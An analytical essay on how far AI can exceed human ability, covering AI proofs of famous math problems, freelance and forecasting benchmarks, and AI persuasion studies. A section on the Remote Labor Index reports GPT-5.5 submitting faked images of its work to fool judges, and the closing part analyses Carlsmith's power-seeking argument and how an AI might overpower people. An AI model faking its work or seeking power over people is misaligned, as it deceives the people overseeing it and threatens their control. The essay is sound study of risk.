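Mathematics has no rating scale or known ceiling, but it has a public list of problems that people have tried and failed to solve. Over six months in 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous of these problems.

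The earliest was a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Suppose you draw nine dots and want as many pairs as possible to be exactly an inch apart. A straight line gives eight pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős found that for a large number of dots, n, a grid with carefully chosen spacing gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

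In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model, which was trained for general reasoning, produced hundreds of pages of argument. It built a highly symmetrical grid in a higher-dimensional space, then flattened it onto the plane in a way that kept many pairs one unit apart. The mathematician Will Sawin soon improved on its arrangement. Much larger improvements may be possible, since the best proved upper limit on the number of pairs is a constant times n^(4/3).

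The next advance came from a failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), Anthropic staff asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and, when that didn't work, told it to "believe in yourself". Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of itself that each worked on part of the task, and improved a known bound in the same area. The work took 31 million output tokens. These would cost about $1,240 at $40 per million, the price Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists for a later public model.

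In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and OpenAI's model proved that they sometimes predict an infinite speed, which no real fluid can have. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that the effort used roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted a method after hearing about the progress he and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, had made on a related problem, but OpenAI denied this.

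On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, about 3,100 fewer than the estimate. The hypothesis guarantees an error of less than about 92,000 at that size and sets similar limits for every larger number.

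Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day.

| Result | Human input | Known scale of the AI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-distance problem, May | One question, then experts who tidied up the proof | Hundreds of pages of reasoning |
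| Bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, August | A request and some encouragement | 31 million output tokens, about 60 subagents |
| Navier–Stokes problem, September | A choice of problem, and a method that people had developed | About 10,000 agents, millions of dollars |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Months of guidance from an expert | More than 250,000 pages of argument |

The Riemann proof is therefore evidence of what an expert and an AI can do together. The August result is smaller, but it is better evidence of what the AI could do with hardly any mathematical help.

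### Patience or new ideas

Several mathematicians who examined the unit-distance proof attributed it largely to patience. The tools already existed, but most experts believed Erdős's conjecture and had spent their time trying to prove it. Jacob Tsimerman told Scientific American that AI systems "can play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians" without getting overwhelmed. When an AI solved another old problem, the Jacobian conjecture, in July, Fortune (2026) noted that a model also has no reputation to lose if it is wrong.

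Melanie Matchett Wood went further and argued that if the experts who checked the proof had spent the same time looking for a counterexample, they would have found one. If she is right, the AI did much better than people had done, but not much better than a few well-directed people could have done. Thomas Bloom stressed that people still had a vital role in digesting and improving the proof.

Daniel Litt called the model lucky to find a problem where experts had missed a fairly simple approach, but he guessed that such problems were not rare. OpenAI's release of hundreds of results in October seems to support that guess. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) counts 706 significant results, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377, most from a single prompt.

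The Navier–Stokes proof also relied on existing work, a method called forcing that came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* quotes Córdoba as being "a little bit in shock" at the news that the method had been enough for the proof.

Patience is a less convincing explanation of the other two results. James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, told Scientific American that the problem Claude made progress on in August had needed "a new real idea", and that the result seemed to provide one. Nearly everyone believed the Riemann hypothesis was true, and people had been trying to prove it for more than 160 years, so they had not been looking in the wrong direction, as they had with Erdős's problem.

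Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said in March that a proof would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. It isn't yet clear whether the actual proof contains the kind of idea Tao expected. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which could mean that it makes a deep new connection or that it took an enormous amount of patient work combining existing results.

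*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, to an argument that people are still working out. It reduces the central step to 13 statements that it doesn't yet prove in ordinary mathematical language.

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil of problems in it. A correct proof would make the room for AI above the best human mathematician on this problem look much smaller.

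Even if patience explains everything, it is a real advantage over people. A mathematician who wrote ten pages a day would need 68 years to write 250,000 pages. The AI's first proof also left plenty of room for improvement, at least in length. A version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, appeared on 25 November, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that one too.

Which of the two explanations is right matters more for predicting what AI will do in other fields. Patience helps most when little is lost by failing and success is easy to recognise, whereas an ability to find deep new ideas should be useful in many more fields. The unit-distance proof, and probably most of the October results, seem to owe more to patience. The August result is the best evidence so far of an ability to find deep new ideas.

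### Paid work

AI systems look much less impressive when they do ordinary jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested them on real freelance work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the test has 240 self-contained projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. The projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. An AI agent does each project from start to finish, and human judges compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

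| Date | Best AI system | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last score comes from Anthropic's announcement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), calls it a large and important gain that shows the model can handle previously impossible tasks. The model still fell short of a single freelancer on most projects, even though the same company's AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

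The 41.3% score may make AI look worse than it is. If two equally good professionals did the same projects and the judges always picked a winner, each would win only half the time. The index counts ties as successes, so a second professional should score above 50%, but probably well below 100%. Without knowing what a second professional would score, we can't tell how far 41.3% is from the human level. Even a perfect score wouldn't show how far AI could surpass a professional, because the index only measures whether AI matched one.

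Failed attempts also make AI's costs less favourable. The projects were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July results, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project. That is a quarter of the average human fee, but at a success rate of 16.1%, Fable 5 needs about six attempts per success. If each attempt used the full budget, a success would cost about $930, plus the cost of checking which attempts had succeeded.

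Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a similar shortfall when it tried AI on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met about 65% of the requirements on average in October. Hong tested six models the following month, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's general index of AI ability, and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

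### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably AI handles simple tasks, using 544 questions in families of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Most people can answer it at a glance, but several leading AI models got it wrong.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and close variants, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

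Arithmetic explains some of the fall. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97^4). People also make mistakes when they answer many easy questions, so 86% may be closer to a real person's score than it sounds.

The choice of questions also exaggerates the weakness, because the researchers began every family with a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore doesn't measure how often AI fails on easy questions in general. But it does show that ability at the hardest tasks doesn't guarantee ability at easy ones, much as KataGo could beat champions and still overlook a ring of stones.

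### Why checking matters

One likely reason AI did so well in mathematics and less well at paid work is that a computer can check a proof. Such checking makes up for unreliable work.

Suppose a task has 100 steps and the AI gets each one right 97% of the time. If it can't detect its mistakes, it will complete the whole task only about 5% of the time (0.97^100). If a checker catches every mistake and the AI gets one more try at each failed step, the chance of failing a step drops from 3% to 0.09%, and the chance of completing the task rises to 91%. With a third try, it rises to 99.7%.

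A reliable checker also makes very unlikely successes useful. If one attempt in 10,000 at a proof succeeds, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which the checker will find. But suppose an AI writes marketing plans, one plan in 10,000 is excellent, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. Among 10,000 plans, the judge will accept about one excellent plan and 100 others. Generating more plans increases both numbers in proportion, so an accepted plan still has only about a 1% chance of being excellent.

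Lean is about as close to a perfect proof checker as anyone has built. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that several independent programs checked Alpöge's proof. Two of these programs come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof. Dozens of people also compiled the code themselves, all within about a day.

Freelance work has no comparable automatic check. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI instead of people to judge the projects in the Remote Labor Index, the AI judges scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high, according to 新智元. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its work, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape.

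How easily work can be graded also affects training. Developers improve models by rewarding successful attempts, and a computer can easily identify millions of these in mathematics and programming. If a judge is easy to fool, the same training rewards work that merely looks good. Hong and colleagues say the reliance on easily graded tasks is one reason AI does better on standard tests than at work.

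Even in mathematics, a computer can check a proof only against the statement it is given. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Lean's standard library, and experts had examined it carefully. For the Navier–Stokes result, however, Torres cites a paper showing that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one, so the computer's check of the Lean proof is little evidence that the written proof is correct. In most jobs, a large part of the task is working out what the client really wants, and no library contains a ready-made statement of that.

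Williams therefore suggests that AI could solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. That is possible, but the Remote Labor Index is some evidence against such a gap being permanent. Although people judge its projects, the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Part of the July improvement came from adding a second AI agent to play a demanding client, which opened the files, compared them with the instructions and sent the work back. So even an imperfect checker can help a lot when it catches obvious faults.

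Checking results helps less when they take years to arrive. A person can check a spreadsheet in an afternoon, but a plan for a new business may take five years to succeed or fail, and even then the owner may not know how much of the outcome was luck.

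## Tasks limited by chance and missing information

A shopkeeper may choose the right street for a second branch, hire good staff, and still lose everything in a flood that nobody could have predicted. More intelligence wouldn't have helped. Elections, wars and prices also depend partly on accidents, so even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong about them. On tasks where experienced people already do about as well as the available information allows, AI has little room to do better.

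The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They think there are only a few real-world tasks on which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. They argue that on many other tasks, most of the remaining error comes from chance, and people are already close to the limit. They make two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

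Trained people working in teams are a demanding baseline, so a chatbot that argues better than a typical internet user doesn't refute either prediction.

The essay's larger claim is that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep a modified form of that claim. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will be limited more by human and organisational change than by those abilities. None of the four theses that summarise their view requires a limit on AI's ability to forecast or persuade, so both predictions could prove wrong without undermining most of their position.

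### What a perfect forecaster can expect

Irreducible uncertainty is the part of an outcome that no amount of thought can predict from the information available. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, shows how much this uncertainty matters. The score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

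If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster says p, then

expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

A forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of a term from chance, which is the same for everyone, and a term from the forecaster's own error. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70% and still expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, because of chance. A forecaster who says 60% expects 0.22. An error of ten percentage points would lose a bookmaker a lot of money, but it makes this score less than 5% worse.

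Such a small difference is also hard to detect. Over 50 independent questions of this kind, the forecaster who always says 60% has about a 22% chance of beating the perfect one. The expected lead would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance after about 320 questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a similar result that a forecaster with some random error wins 24% of 50-question tournaments against a perfect one.

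Scores alone don't show how close a forecaster is to the limit, because nobody can observe q. A forecaster may be well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and still be far from the limit. Perhaps a better forecaster reading the same newspapers could divide those events into two equal groups, one with a 95% chance and the other with 45%, and expect a score of about 0.15 instead of 0.21. In that case, some of the error that looked like chance would have come from something the first forecaster failed to think of.

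### A horizon for the weather

Weather is one of the few subjects with a theory of how far ahead anyone could predict. In the early 1960s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found that a tiny change in the starting numbers of a simple weather model grew until the new forecast looked nothing like the original. Real forecasts always start with small errors, because nobody can measure the whole atmosphere exactly.

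If errors doubled at a constant rate, better measurements would always help. With a doubling time of a day and a half, measuring ten times as precisely would add about five days to the useful range of a forecast, and doing so again would add another five. Lorenz argued in 1969 that the gains run out, because errors in small features of the weather grow faster than errors in large ones. In a simple version of the theory, an error spreads to features twice as large in a time proportional to the size of the feature to the power of 2/3. Each step between smaller features therefore takes only 0.63 times as long as the next step up. If the last and largest step takes five days, an error that starts out almost infinitely small will ruin the forecast after

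5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks. Beyond that, they can still say that July will probably be warmer than January, but not whether it will rain on July 20th.

Weather forecasts still improved for decades within this horizon. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet reported in *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction* (2015) that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had gained about a day of useful range per decade. Satellites, faster computers and better ways of combining observations with models all contributed. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that reducing errors in the starting conditions tenfold could extend forecasts in the middle latitudes by up to five more days.

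AI has further improved weather forecasts. Google DeepMind's GenCast, which was trained on about 40 years of weather data, makes a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one specialised chip. In 2024 its developers reported that it did better than the leading European system on 97% of 1,320 measures.

Even in weather forecasting, the limit is less certain than it used to be, though the two-week estimate may well hold. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used another AI model, GraphCast, and adjusted the starting conditions of its forecasts to fit the weather that followed. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. This method can't produce real forecasts, because it requires knowing the later weather. Part of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults, since the same starting conditions reduced a different model's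 errors by at most 21%. Tobias Selz and George Craig had also found that an AI weather model failed to reproduce the fast growth of very small errors that causes Lorenz's limit.

Someone who knew of the horizon in 1970 could have correctly predicted that daily forecasts a month ahead would never be much good, but five-day forecasts still had considerable room to improve. Political forecasting has no equivalent of Lorenz's theory, so the claim that people are near the limit there depends almost entirely on how well people and machines do in practice.

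### Machines against superforecasters

Superforecasters are people who repeatedly finished near the top in forecasting tournaments, originally those run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues for American intelligence agencies. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with AI on a test, ForecastBench. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. The other half comes from "market" questions about world events, which the institute takes from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen.

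AI was quickly catching up with human superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the best model's Brier score improved from 0.117 to 0.102 in the year to October 2025, which left it 0.017 behind the superforecasters. The institute expected AI to match them in November 2026, with an uncertainty range of January 2026 to November 2027.

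Superforecasters still had a clear lead over AI on market questions in April 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives Brier scores of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. Good Judgment sells their forecasts, so it benefits if superforecasters stay ahead.

By July, superforecasters had lost nearly all of their lead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several models. In preliminary results on dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked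 above the superforecasters.

ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, which Epoch AI describes as a scale on which 50% is an uninformed guess and 100% is perfect. The AI company Lightning Rod reported that month that the superforecaster median was still first overall at 69.3 and its own system was fourth at 67.7. The published figures fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so these two correspond to Brier scores of roughly 0.094 and 0.104. Saying 60% instead of 70% about an event with a 70% chance would worsen a forecaster's expected Brier score by about the same amount.

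But the superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI is being compared with a snapshot of human performance. The superforecasters also had to answer many questions quickly and didn't work in teams, so the test doesn't cover the strongest form of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn of 2026.

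Repeated testing is another problem. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who worried that, with enough entries, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

Some AI systems also scored well by copying. Given the current market forecasts, GPT-4.5 submitted exactly the same number on 26 of 122 questions and was usually very close on the rest. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) looked at all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. After allowing for the number of tests, none had reliably beaten the market price it was given, and 442 had done worse. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest.

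A preprint from the company Vaticinus, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), gives a reason to doubt that the market price is about as good as a forecast can be. Combining the price with a less accurate forecast can still improve on the price if the forecaster knows something the market doesn't. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, leading models added almost nothing in this way, and newer models were no better. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much. The human result comes from only one round, but if it holds up, neither the market nor the AI systems had reached the highest possible accuracy.

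Live tournaments in which people and programs answer the same questions give a better comparison. In spring 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus matched ten of its professional forecasters against the ten best AI bots on 99 questions, such as what American petrol would cost in April. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it together, but the bots couldn't see their forecasts.

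The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A negative average means the professionals did better. The last column converts the average back into a ratio, so 82% means the bots typically gave the actual outcome 82% of the probability the professionals did.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' probability relative to professionals' |
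|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 98.8% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) found that the professionals' summer lead was far too small to distinguish from luck. Four individual professionals still finished ahead of every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

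Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he now thinks they are close, and notes that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament in August. He works with a company that makes one of the bots.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first prediction has narrowly held so far. *AI is Not Normal Technology* already counts their predictions among those that are false or soon will be, which seems premature for forecasting. AI would reach parity with people whether it was going to overtake them or stop there because people are near the ceiling. If the bots' score stays around zero for several years while the underlying models improve greatly at other tasks, it would be good evidence for a ceiling, while a steady lead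 for the bots would be evidence against one. The change between spring and summer is too small to favour either conclusion.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that arguments about what it can't do will no longer matter. That may be right about limits on skill, but greater skill affects only the second term of the Brier formula. To reduce the first, a system would need information it doesn't yet have.

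### Changing people's minds

A persuader also faces uncertainty, because they can't see the other person's experiences, loyalties and moods. People can notice that someone is trying to influence them. A reader of AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, comments that people who feel thwarted work out what is getting in their way and change their behaviour, which makes them harder to influence.

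In several experiments in 2025, AI was at least as persuasive as ordinary people. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate a topic online with either a person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political leaning. When GPT-4 had those facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64% of the debates in which the two were not equally persuasive, but there was no reliable difference when it lacked them.

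*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, by Philipp Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, comes closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction. The researchers gave 1,242 Americans a quiz. During the quiz, some chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. The researchers paid human persuaders for success and quiz takers for accuracy, so accepting a wrong answer went against a quiz taker's own interest.

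| Aim of the persuader | Correct answers with a human persuader | Correct answers with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer | 78% | 82% |
| A wrong answer | 62% | 55% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, so when Claude misled quiz takers, it lowered their accuracy about twice as much as a human persuader did. But the quiz takers had only a little money at stake and often had no strong opinion about the answer. Persuading someone to hand over their savings is much harder, although human fraudsters sometimes succeed.

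The human persuaders in both experiments were ordinary participants, whereas the prediction is about trained people. In a 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues with 4,955 Americans, messages that GPT-4 wrote about divisive political issues were about as persuasive as those by experts in political communication. A meta-analysis published the same year by Lukas Hölbling, Stefan Feuerriegel and others also found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

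 It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, and the average difference was only 0.02 standard deviations.

Conversation seems to give AI more room to persuade than written messages do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing it how to argue increased it by up to 27%. A tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added only about 1.6 percentage points to its effect on people's views. The most persuasive versions made more factual claims, and a larger share of those claims were false. The experiment included no human persuaders, so it shows that AI persuasion can still improve, but not how it compares with a skilled campaigner's.

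Hause Lin and colleagues compared AI indirectly with the work of professionals. Before the 2024 American election, they had 2,306 people talk with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect that earlier researchers had measured for television-style political adverts. But a conversation takes longer than an advert, and a good human canvasser might have done as well in the same time.

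These experiments are evidence that ordinary people are not close to being as persuasive as it is possible to be. They are much weaker evidence about trained people, and they mostly measured opinions that people could change without consequences. They also tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the results may understate what AI can do now.

### Getting round the limit

When missing information limits how well a task can be done, getting more information raises the limit. For example, if an engineer gives a pump a 70% chance of failing this month and has no other information, the best expected Brier score is 0.21. A sensor that correctly tells a failing pump from a sound one 90% of the time would lower the best expected score to about 0.08. That improvement is more than twelve times the gain from correcting a forecast from 60% to 70%.

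The engineer can also replace the worn part. If that reduces the chance of failure to 1%, the best expected score falls to about 0.01, and the pump keeps working, which matters more than the forecast. Tournament rules exclude this option because forecasters usually can't affect the events they predict. Companies, governments and AI agents often can affect them. For example, an agent could run an experiment, ask the people involved, or sign a contract that removes the uncertainty.

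An AI can't always get the information it lacks. A voter who hasn't decided can't tell anyone how they will vote, some experiments take years, and rivals hide their plans. Genewein and colleagues point out that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate.

A small gain in accuracy can also be worth a lot. Suppose a prediction market sells a contract for 60 cents that pays a dollar if an event happens, and the true chance is 70%. Someone who knows this can make their money grow fastest in the long run by betting a quarter of it each time. A win multiplies their money by about 1.17 and a loss by 0.75, for typical growth of 2.2% per bet. After about 500 such bets in a row, $35 would typically become $2 million, even though the bettor's Brier score is only 0.01 better than the market's.

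The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports that the founder of a forecasting company told him its AI had made exactly that much from $35 in seven months. Such a gain is arithmetically possible without extraordinary foresight. But a market rarely misprices so many events by ten points, large bets move the price, and founders whose AI lost money are less likely to talk about it. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* argues that Alexander is too quick to extrapolate AI's progress, and that he would give Narayanan and Kapoor too much credit even if they turned out to be right about irreducible error.

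Chance also doesn't limit how fast an AI can make forecasts or how many it can make. In the spring tournament, the Metaculus professionals answered 99 questions, while the bots attempted all 297, with 90 minutes for each. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a forecast that costs $10 today would cost about a cent in five years. A hospital could then get a forecast for every patient's recovery, and a shipping firm could get one for every container. Hardly anyone hires a superforecaster for decisions like these, so an AI that only matched the best human forecasters would still improve greatly on current practice.

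The same is true of persuasion. If a canvasser has 20 conversations a day and changes one vote in every hundred, changing 10,000 votes takes a million conversations, or 50,000 days of work. An AI no more persuasive than the canvasser could hold them all in a day, if a million voters were willing to talk to it.

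## What follows for the danger from advanced AI

Chess engines are far better than any person at chess and threaten nobody, whereas an AI no more persuasive than a good canvasser could perhaps swing an election by talking to enough voters. So the amount of headroom on a task tells us little about danger by itself. To get from "higher performance is possible" to "AI could overpower people", an argument has to show that:

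1. someone can build a machine that performs better than people, at a price they are willing to pay
2. it is better at tasks that bring power, such as strategy, engineering, hacking and persuasion
3. its lead is large enough to beat the people who would oppose it, who would work in groups and have AI tools of their own
4. the lead grows faster than those people can respond
5. the machine has aims that bring it into conflict with them
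6. their defences fail.

Evidence about headroom can support most of these steps, but it doesn't show what a machine would aim at.

### A version that needs only a modest lead

The argument in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) requires fairly little room above human ability. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power. They don't have to be better than people at everything.

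Carlsmith expects many such systems to have a reason to seek power, because most goals are easier to reach with more money and computers and less interference. The table lists his six claims about the period up to 2070, with the probability he gave each in 2021. Each probability is conditional on the claims above it being true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
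| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

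Multiplying these gives about 5%. A year later, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Headroom mainly affects the probabilities of the first and fifth claims. Certainty about the first would raise Carlsmith's estimate from 5% to only about 8%, because most of his doubt is about the other claims. Doubling the probability of the fifth, perhaps because AI has a very large lead, would double the estimate. A high maximum therefore strengthens his argument but isn't necessary for it.

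Carlsmith is also cautious about the comparison that Bostrom and others draw between people and animals. He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. And chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can control much of how AI develops.

### A much higher bar

Genewein and colleagues set a far more demanding bar for superintelligence, requiring a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts at virtually everything. They also considered an even higher bar, which a system would meet only if adding a large group of people to it barely changed its performance.

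A system that met either bar would be a formidable opponent, but an AI could be dangerous while falling well short of both. An AI that could break into most computers, for example, could be dangerous even if it forecast elections no better than people do. Genewein and colleagues also remark that a system that only matched experts, but did so across a broad set of tasks, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

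Running many AI systems could make up for much of any limit on how capable each one is. If computing costs fall by a factor of four each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, computing that costs $1 billion today will cost about $15,000 in eight years. Anyone who could afford one expert-level system today could then afford tens of thousands, and these systems could share what they learn by copying it to each other. They might still make the same mistakes, and some work can't be split up among them.

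Even a system above the higher bar could lose to people because, as Ord points out, an optimal reasoner can still be beaten at an unbalanced game. People would start with control of the power stations, the weapons and the law, which is a bit like starting a chess game with several extra pieces. A lot of headroom would let an AI overcome a larger disadvantage, just as the chess engine Leela can beat grandmasters when it starts without one of its knights.

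People would also have AI to help defend them. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes for them. An attacker could use the same ability to break in. If defenders have equally good systems and install the fixes in time, the gap between AI and unaided people may matter less than the gap between a hostile AI and the defenders' AI.

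### How a small edge adds up

Suppose an AI and its opponents compete in a series of contests, and whoever wins the majority wins overall. If the contests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in another, even a small edge in each contest becomes a larger edge overall.

| AI's chance in each contest | Wins most of 11 | Wins most of 101 | Wins most of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
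| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | almost 100% |

A 55% chance of winning a contest is equivalent to a lead of about 35 Elo points, roughly what chess players gain from moving first. A player with that lead isn't superhuman, but has about an 84% chance of winning the majority of 101 contests.

Real conflicts rarely consist of independent contests with fixed odds. If all 101 contests depend on one thing, such as whether a certain kind of software is secure, they amount to a single contest and the AI's chance is back to 55%. If they fall into five equal groups, each won or lost as a whole, its chance is 59%. Opponents also learn from losing, and a machine with a hidden weakness can lose repeatedly for the same reason, as the Go programs did.

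Winning a contest can also give the winner more resources for the next one. Suppose that an AI starts with 10 units of money and computing power, people start with 90, and each contest moves one unit from the loser to the winner. If the AI has a 50% chance of winning each contest, it has a 10% chance of ending up with everything. Raising its chance of winning each contest to 55% raises that to 87%. But this assumes that people keep competing and that their 90 units don't improve their odds, both of which seem unlikely.

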